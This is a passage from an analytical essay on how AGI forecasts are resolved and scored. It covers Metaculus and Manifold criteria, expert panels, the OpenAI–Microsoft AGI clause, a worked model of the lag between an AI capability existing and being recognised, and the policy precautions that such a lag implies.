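| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
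| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The figures in the last row are more likely from October than from July, although a search listing dates them to 26 July. Another copy from that day shows different figures, 23 August 2028 and October 2032. The weakly general question had also gained 65 comments since the June figures, more than in the eight months before them.

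Between August 2025 and June 2026, a period of less than ten months, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 14 months later. Forecasters may have decided that nobody was going to run the tests. They are unlikely to have concluded that AI was getting further from passing a school maths exam, because it improved quickly during that time. By October the median had moved earlier again, by more than nine months.

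In the October forecast, forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of them had probably not updated old predictions. But backdating means a past date can still turn out to be right, because Metaculus might decide in 2028 that a model described in the summer of 2026 had qualified.

On a related question, the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Adding this to the median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. Adding medians is crude, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the first general AI. Superintelligence could still come first under these rules, because a system must assemble the model Ferrari to count as the first general AI, and a superintelligence might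 not be connected to a robot that could do this.

### Disputes over the criteria

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick posted that AI had met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the forecasting question requires a single system to meet all four criteria. A later model can presumably do what these three did, but someone would still have to demonstrate that or credibly report it.

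The SAT criterion allows no more than nine SAT exams in a model's training data, which may be harder to satisfy than the maths. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which almost certainly includes more than nine. A trader on Manifold doubted that anyone would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". A model that can write mathematics research papers could therefore fail to qualify because its training data included too many SAT exams.

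The Turing test causes a similar problem. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a model that refuses like a commercial chatbot reveals that it isn't human. A developer could easily train a version that imitates a person convincingly, but the forecasting question can't resolve until such a system exists.

Other traders disagreed about which criteria AI had yet to meet. One thought only the Turing test and unification remained, and another replied that no system had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required standard. Forecasters also suspect one another of ignoring the rules and predicting when their own idea of AGI will arrive. If many do, the median mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can tell how much of it reflects the four tests.

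### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks whether most members of its own expert panel will agree that AGI exists, instead of using a list of tests. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, is 2047.

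People often quote 2050 without the condition. If we treat the panel as a single forecaster, the chance of agreement by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. The unconditional chance reaches 50 per cent in a later year, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent.

The other 20 per cent covers both the case where nobody builds an AGI this century and the case where somebody does but most of the panel never accepts that it is one, because the question resolves the same way in both.

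Part of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from how AGI is defined. According to Lee, the panel's AGI has to outperform the top tenth of experts in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An AI that did most office work as well as an ordinary employee could automate that work but would not qualify, so panellists would be right to say that AGI did not exist. Anyone who took the panel's date as the date of automation would therefore expect automation too late, even if the experts were not slow to recognise AI's abilities.

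Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a reason to expect some delay in recognising AI abilities. He scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This shows that experts have been bad at predicting new abilities, but it is weaker evidence that they would fail to recognise an ability after somebody had demonstrated it.

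### Announcements and consensus

A question's resolution can also depend on what a company says. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and the question resolved No. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that a major laboratory would claim before the end of the year that it had developed AGI.

Questions that resolve on a company's claim to have AGI are easy to judge if the company speaks clearly. The outcome depends on the claim and not on what the system can do, so a question resolves to Yes if the company exaggerates and to No if a developer has AGI but doesn't announce it. The claim can also be unclear. Greg Brockman's claim about Astra was his own and not OpenAI's, so a judge would have needed a rule about who speaks for the company.

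Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve to Yes if "in retrospect by the end of 2025" AI had reached weak AGI and industry experts agreed. When asked what would happen if nobody had run the Turing test, the market's creator said he would resolve it to Yes if he believed the system qualified and most industry experts agreed. A system that had not taken the test could therefore count, but only if experts recognised its ability before the deadline.

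The creator also said that he expected AI to reach weak AGI by then but was betting on No because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it. He would decide whether the experts had agreed, so his bet gave him a stake in his own decision, although only in play money. Another trader objected that industry experts have products to sell, and compared relying on them to asking a car salesman how good the car is.

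Some markets open before their criteria are final. In the discussion of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, traders compare a long Turing test under expert questioning with a test of whether AI could do a remote worker's job. One notes that a leading market's criteria are still a draft, which its creator may change "to better match the spirit of the question". This lets the creator fix a bad rule, but people who bet early may end up with a bet on a different question.

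### A bet on what would be feasible

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is the best attempt to count abilities that nobody has demonstrated. If AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone betting purely for money would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to take Brundage's side.

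Marcus and Brundage want the judges to decide whether the tasks are technically feasible at modest cost, and suggest a budget of $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A system does not fail merely because nobody has tried it on a task with no commercial value. The budget also defines a reasonable cost for building a harness. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so they can use evidence that appears after the deadline about what was possible before it.

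In a post quoted by gleem, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That doesn't settle the bet, because its terms require the judges to consider what a competent team could have achieved. They will have to estimate how well systems that nobody built would have performed, and two careful judges could easily disagree.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

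For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which recognising AGI would have had large financial consequences. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI was reached, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

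The charter does not specify who measures the work. The 2023 contract reportedly set a test of $100 billion in profits, but somebody would still have had to judge in advance whether OpenAI's systems could make that much. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature declaration.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI.

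OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early recognition and Microsoft from late recognition. This arrangement was better than most for testing a claim, because each company had a reason to look for evidence that the other would prefer to ignore. Microsoft also had more access than an ordinary outsider, since its research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. But the procedure began with a declaration by OpenAI, so the panel would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had failed to notice that it had an AGI, or had kept quiet for a reason that mattered more to it than the payments. The published terms also tied the end of the payments to the panel's verification rather than to the system's first appearance, and they mention no backdating.

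In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, reproduced by OpenAI, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. They dropped the process on 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

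Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) points out that executives began to announce AGI only about four months later. The change of contract may not have caused the announcements, since Astra had just come out, but it did reduce their consequences. Under the October terms, if OpenAI had formally declared AGI, a panel of experts would have had to examine Astra, and Microsoft's money would have depended on their conclusion. By September 2026, a declaration no longer required this examination.

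### Which date goes on the record

The rules differ most in how they treat a system that is able but unrecognised.

| Question or contract | What settles it | Who judges | Date recorded | Able but unrecognised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, or a credible claim by the developer | Author and two experts, if people disagree | First public description of the system | Question stays open, with backdating later |
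| First general AI | Four tests, a credible claim or a committee's vote | Author and two experts | First public description of the system | Committee could accept it without a test |
| Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | The panellists | When they agree | Doesn't count until most accept it |
| Claim about GPT-5 | OpenAI says that GPT-5 is AGI | Metaculus | When OpenAI says so | Resolves to No |
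| "Weak AGI" by the end of 2025 | Creator believes it and most industry experts concur | The market's creator | Yes or No at the deadline | Resolves to No |
| Ten-task bet | Eight tasks feasible at modest cost | Judges both sides accept | Yes or No for the end of 2027 | Can count, if the judges are persuaded |
| OpenAI–Microsoft, October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and experts verify it | Independent panel | When the panel verifies it | No effect until OpenAI declares it |

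In the invented timeline, Metaculus's date rule gives 2029 or 2031. A question about the developer's announcement would resolve to 2031 if the company published its conclusion immediately, and one about expert agreement would resolve to 2033. Only a rule like the bet's could give 2028, and only if the judges believed that a team could have built the harness that year.

### Written tests or expert judgement

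Written tests let forecasters know what they are predicting and check the result. But the Metaculus tests are all short. A system could pass every one and still be unable to manage a project for a month, which many jobs require. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76 per cent chance that its creator will find it absurd to use the term "AGI" for the system that resolves the harder question. Very few people have traded in this market, and it depends on one person's opinion, but the worry is reasonable. The creator would look for basic limitations that stop the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines.

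The same tests can also be too strict. A system without a robot body could do all the world's accounting and still be unable to assemble the Ferrari. The Metaculus dates could be too early or too late as forecasts of when knowledge work will be automated, and anyone using them has to decide which error is larger. I expect the tests for the weakly general question to be too easy in substance, although their detailed requirements are too awkward.

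 The tests themselves are short and old, while conditions such as the limit on SAT exams could hold up a far more capable system.

Experts can ignore a missing robot arm, notice that a model has memorised the exam, and give weight to months of real work. But other people cannot easily check why experts changed their minds. A panel might agree that AGI has arrived in the month of an impressive launch because everyone is talking about it, or refuse for years because the term has gone out of favour. If a question resolves on expert agreement, its resolution may also show only when an argument over the word AGI ended.

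A fixed definition, like the one given to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, leaves less room for arguing over what "AGI" means. It would help more to ask the same experts separately which jobs AI can do and when they think it first could do them. The first answers would show whether the experts had recognised the ability, and the second would provide an estimate of the capability date, which none of the main forecasts now offers.

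## How a recognition lag changes a forecast

Even if experts did estimate the capability date, a forecaster would still need an estimate of the recognition lag to work out when people will agree that the ability exists. Let C be the capability date, L the lag, and R the recognition date for a stated group, such as most experts. Then:

R = C + L

Means add in the same way. If the mean capability date is 2030 and the mean lag is two years, the mean recognition date is 2032. But a forecast of AGI often has no mean, because it leaves some chance that AGI never arrives. Forecasters therefore usually quote medians, and the median recognition date can differ from the median capability date plus the median lag.

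### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster is predicting when an AI will first be able to do most knowledge work (all the numbers here are invented). The second column of the table gives the chance that this happens in each year, and the remaining 30 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that it never happens. The forecaster gives a 25 per cent chance to no recognition lag, 50 per cent to a lag of two years and 25 per cent to one of four years, and assumes that the lag does not depend on when the ability arrives.

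| Year | Ability first exists | Exists by end of year | Recognised by end of year | Exists, if still unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% | 6.25% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% | 15% | 29% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 2030 | 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 36% |
| 2031 | 10% | 70% | 48.75% | 41% |

Experts will recognise the ability by the end of 2028 only if it arrives by then with no lag or arrives in 2026 with a two-year lag. The chance of this is 0.25 × 40 + 0.5 × 10, or 15 per cent.

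The lag has a mean and a median of two years, but it moves the median date by three years, from 2029 for capability to 2032 for recognition. The chance of recognition is 48.75 per cent by 2031 and at least 57.5 per cent by 2032.

If the lag were always two years, the chance of recognition by the end of 2031 would be 50 per cent. With no lag, the chance would be 20 points higher, because an ability that arrived in 2030 or 2031 would also be recognised in time. With a four-year lag, it would be 25 points lower, because an ability that arrived in 2028 or 2029 would be recognised too late. The forecaster thinks no lag and a four-year lag are equally likely, so allowing for both lowers the forecast.

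### The chance that the ability already exists

The last column answers the question at the centre of the scenario: if nobody has recognised the ability yet, how likely is it to exist already? Write F_C(t) for the probability that the capability date has come by the end of year t, and F_R(t) for the same probability for the recognition date. People cannot correctly recognise an ability before it exists, so every case in which R has come is also a case in which C has come. The chance that the ability exists but nobody has recognised it is therefore F_C(t) − F_R(t). Dividing by the chance that nobody has recognised it gives:

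P(C ≤ t | R > t) = (F_C(t) − F_R(t)) / (1 − F_R(t))

At the end of 2028, this probability is (0.40 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.25/0.85, or about 29 per cent. The formula fails if people might accept a system as able when it isn't, because recognition could then come before the ability.

The result depends heavily on the lag. The next table keeps the same capability dates and changes only the lag.

| Lag | Mean lag | Median recognition date | Chance the ability exists, if unrecognised at the end of 2028 |
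|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 years | 2029 | 0% |
| Always 1 year | 1 year | 2030 | 20% |
| 80% none, 20% ten years | 2 years | 2031 | 12% |
| 25% none, 50% two years, 25% four years | 2 years | 2032 | 29% |
| Always 2 years | 2 years | 2031 | 33% |
| Always 5 years | 5 years | 2034 | 40% |

Three of these lags have a mean of two years but give chances from 12 to 33 per cent. A forecaster who states only the average lag therefore leaves out most of what matters. For example, if experts usually recognise an ability at once but very occasionally take ten years, an ability that nobody has recognised probably doesn't exist.

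The chance that the ability exists in 2028 can't exceed 40 per cent, however long the lag, because that was the chance before anyone considered the lack of recognition. A long lag can make the lack of recognition worthless as evidence that the ability is absent, but can't make it evidence that the ability exists. In the original example, an ability that existed by the end of 2028 would still be unrecognised 62.5 per cent of the time. If the ability did not exist, the lack of recognition would be certain, which is only 1.6 times as likely. Similarly, an unresolved forecasting question is weak evidence that AGI is absent if the question's judges may take years to notice it.

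The chance of an unrecognised ability also rises every year in the first table, from 8 per cent to 41 per cent, although nothing visible happens. The rise comes entirely from the original forecast, in which the ability is more likely to have arrived as time passes. The lack of visible signs still lowers the estimate, which would otherwise be 70 per cent for 2031.

All these results assume that the length of the lag doesn't depend on when the ability arrives, which is doubtful. Very fast progress could bring the ability early and also shorten the lag, because new models would soon make the ability obvious. If experts recognised every ability that arrived by 2028 in the year it arrived, the chance of a hidden one would be zero. If an early arrival meant that one company was far ahead and keeping quiet, the chance could be the full 40 per cent.

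### Scoring forecasts when recognition is late

A lag can also change who appears to be the better forecaster. Suppose two people agree on every number in the first table, but one submits the chances for the capability date and the other submits those for the recognition date. The ability then arrives in 2028, and experts recognise it in 2030.

Metaculus bases its scoring on the log score. For a question with a fixed list of answers, its *Scores FAQ* defines this as the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the right answer, so a score closer to zero is better. Treating each year as an answer gives these results.

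| Rule | Date recorded | Score of the capability forecast | Score of the recognition forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With backdating | 2028 | −1.90 | −2.44 |
| Without backdating | 2030 | −2.30 | −2.08 |

If two people hold identical beliefs, but one forecasts when a capability will arrive and the other when it will be recognised, the first wins only if the question's resolution is backdated. Metaculus's general rules provide for full backdating, but its AGI questions backdate only to the first public description of the system.

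With full backdating, forecasters also have to consider dates that have already passed. At the end of 2028, the forecaster in the example should put about 3 per cent on 2026 and 13 per cent each on 2027 and 2028. These add up to the 29 per cent chance that the ability already exists. A forecaster who puts all the probability on future dates is claiming that there is no lag.

A recognition lag can lower a forecaster's score more sharply on yes-or-no questions with a deadline. On Metaculus's baseline scale, on which a forecast of 50 per cent scores zero, an 80 per cent forecast earns 68 points if the answer is Yes and loses 132 if it is No. If somebody gives 80 per cent to an ability that arrives in time but goes unrecognised, the question could resolve to No, and they would score 200 points less than if it had correctly resolved to Yes. Metaculus can correct a resolution that was wrong given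 the information available at the time, but this would not obviously help if the judges had reasonably answered No in 2028 and a university group found in 2031 that the AI had already had the ability.

Forecasters who are right about the capability date may therefore look wrong until the lag ends. They also can't point to past successes. Sarma and colleagues observe that no forecast of AGI has resolved, and cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. So outsiders have good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have been right all along.

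A trader might hope to profit before the question resolves. *Mantic Monday*, from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a bet on global temperatures in 2121. Someone who buys at 50 cents can sell at 80 cents after ten years if warming in those years has persuaded other people that the bet will pay off. This works only if information comes out gradually. A trader who correctly suspects that a laboratory has a secret AGI may see no change in the price until the laboratory announces it.

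A lag can even raise a correct forecaster's final score. Metaculus averages scores from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and scores the time after an early resolution as zero. This prevents people from gaming questions such as whether there will be a Moon landing before 2030. Only a Yes can come early, so they could otherwise start near 100 per cent and lower their forecast towards the deadline. A forecaster who always gives 80 per cent on an AGI question scheduled to stay open for 14 years gets an average score of 19 if it resolves to Yes after four years. If people take another two years to notice the AGI, and the site counts forecasts until then, the average is 29.

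Waiting for points can also distort the forecasts themselves. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) notes that Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but only after the scheduled end date if it doesn't happen. Someone who wants points quickly therefore has a reason to care more about being right if the answer is Yes. If p is the person's honest probability, and they value a point paid after a Yes at y and one paid after a No at n, the forecast that maximises the expected value of a single log score is:

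q = py / (py + (1 − p)n)

Suppose that a person's honest probability of a Yes, p, is 40 per cent, that points lose 10 per cent of their value with each year of waiting, and that the question awards points after two years for a Yes and ten for a No. The best forecast is then 61 per cent. A two-year recognition lag delays the points for a Yes and lowers the best forecast to 56 per cent, still well above the 40 per cent the person believes. Nobody can observe people's honest probabilities, so the paper looks for this effect by comparing forecasts of events with fixed dates to forecasts of events that could happen at any time.

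Some scoring rules create the same temptation for people who don't mind waiting. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a rule that multiplies a forecaster's score by their participation rate. The rule rewards inflated early forecasts on questions that are unlikely to resolve soon but whose answer would be predictable if they did, such as whether somebody will make an announcement. Whether a company will announce AGI is one such question.

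Comparing forecasters' records before all the deadlines have passed can also mislead. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined Metaculus events whose outcomes were already known although their scheduled resolution dates were still in the future. Only 35 events, or 1.7 per cent of the sample, fell into this group, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked. A question about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 can resolve to Yes in 2030 but not to No, so a record compiled in 2030 would include such questions only if they had resolved to Yes. A recognition lag would remove some of those as well, because people would have overlooked the abilities that should have resolved them.

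### Stating the lag in advance

Someone who believes that AGI already exists can always explain why it hasn't been recognised by assuming a longer lag. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar defence, in which forecasters whose prediction has failed insist that the event will happen eventually. The belief in unrecognised AGI is even harder to refute, because its holders can insist that the event has already happened.

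The lags in the invented example show how this can begin reasonably. Suppose a believer is certain the ability arrived in 2026 and expects a lag of two years on average. If nobody has recognised it by the end of 2026, the believer can rule out a lag of zero, and the expected lag rises to two years and eight months. If nobody has by the end of 2028, only the four-year lag is left. The expected lag has doubled, but the believer has made no error so far. If 2030 also ends without recognition, no lag on the original list fits, and the believer has to give up the claim that the ability arrived in 2026. Adding a six-year lag at that point would make the claim impossible to refute.

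Tetlock and colleagues recommend that, before seeing the results, opposing camps agree on how much each outcome should change their confidence. For a recognition lag, both those who expect one and sceptics would have to name the ability, the group that has to accept it and the chance of each length of lag. A sceptic who thinks that experts would notice AGI within six months can be wrong too, if a test in 2031 shows that a stored model from 2028 could already do the work.

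A believer in delayed recognition could avoid refutation by naming a very wide range of lags, but would score worse than a rival who correctly named a narrow one. If the believer spreads the recognition date evenly over 20 years and the rival spreads it evenly over two, the believer gives each year 5 per cent and the rival gives each 50 per cent. If recognition then comes in one of the rival's two years, the believer's log score is −3.0 and the rival's is −0.7.

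Forecasting sites could also include questions about the lag. Metaculus already has conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens and if it does not. In a useful pair, they would estimate the chance that most experts will accept by the end of 2030 that AI can do most knowledge work, depending on whether judges later find that a system existing in 2028 could do it. On the invented figures, the chance is about 81 per cent if such a system existed. Metaculus would annul that forecast if the judges found no such system, so forecasters would be scored on the lag only if one had existed. They might have to wait many years for the judges' decision.

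### Six doublings in two years

Developers keep building better systems during a recognition lag. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times in a two-year lag, growing by a factor of 64. If the first system to qualify could complete tasks that take a person a month, the best system at the time of recognition could complete tasks that take a person more than five years. In a four-year lag, the horizon would double twelve times, growing by a factor of 4,096. If it doubles only once a year, it grows by a factor of 4 in two years.

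A horizon 64 times as long does not make a system 64 times as intelligent, and the trend may not continue. If it does, secrecy or an argument over definitions would explain the lag better than poor tests would. But a government that began preparing for the first system able to automate work only once experts recognised it would be preparing for a system far less capable than the developers' latest. Alexander gives even odds that superhuman AI will follow AGI in less than four years. In that case, a two-year lag could use up much of the time to prepare for superhuman AI.

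### Precautions that can't wait for recognition

Sarma and colleagues recommend a different trigger for each kind of policy. Security and safety measures should depend on what AI systems have been shown to do, whether or not the systems are being sold. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments therefore need access to leading systems before release, and staff able to test them. Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

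Economic policy can usually wait for visible effects, such as lost jobs, lower wages or a change in productivity. If people are slow to recognise what an AI can do but nobody has lost a job to it, there is nobody to compensate yet. However, governments need years to set up retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Sarma and colleagues recommend building these early and using them when the effects appear. They also warn that AI could replace so many kinds of work so quickly that retraining would not help.

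The security advice has a gap when recognition is slow, because an ability can exist for years before anyone demonstrates it, as with the 2028 model in the invented timeline. A precaution against an undemonstrated ability has to depend on how likely that ability is to exist.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage in any year when the ability exists. It is worth its cost once the chance that the ability exists exceeds 10 per cent. On the figures in the first table, the chance that an unrecognised ability exists passes 10 per cent by the end of 2027, while the median recognition date is 2032. If the precaution would prevent only $2 billion of damage, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. It stays below 50 per cent through 2031, so waiting would be better.

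This favours starting early with measures whose burden is small compared with the harm they prevent, such as protecting a model from theft, testing it before staff use it widely and keeping old models for later study. Burdensome restrictions on everyone who uses AI need stronger evidence. Measures that require many countries to agree may have to wait until superintelligence is recognised, though officials can draft them beforehand.

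Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make planners reconsider a forecast of slow progress, such as an AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude "leads" was 26 per cent in August 2026, though it may not measure the same thing. They advise against tying an automatic response to such signs, because AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted difficult benchmarks without much change in policy, and people dispute what each result means. But if officials can always decide that a result does not count, they can keep postponing action, just as someone who believes in a recognition lag can keep extending it. Officials could at least commit in advance to holding a review within a month of such a sign.

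### The cost of being wrong

In the invented example, there is a 29 per cent chance that an unrecognised ability exists at the end of 2028. Anyone who acts on that chance will probably be taking precautions against something that isn't there. If the ability first appears in 2031, a government that began spending $1 billion a year on precautions in 2028 will have spent $3 billion before there was anything to guard against.

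The money may be the smallest loss. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules could burden new companies more than established ones and discourage open-source development, leaving power with a few laboratories. Rules could also prevent people from using AI for defence, such as against cyberattacks, or put researchers off projects that would have succeeded. Nobody can count the inventions that never happened, so officials may give these losses too little weight. An argument from catastrophic risk can justify almost any precaution if the imagined damage is large enough. In the calculation above, raising the damage from $10 billion to $10 trillion would justify spending $1 billion a year to guard against a 0.01 per cent chance.

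The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Giving a precaution an expiry date would reduce the first danger, because a government would have to justify renewing it after, say, two years, using the test results available by then. An expiry date would do less for a company that had already closed or a research project that had lost its staff.
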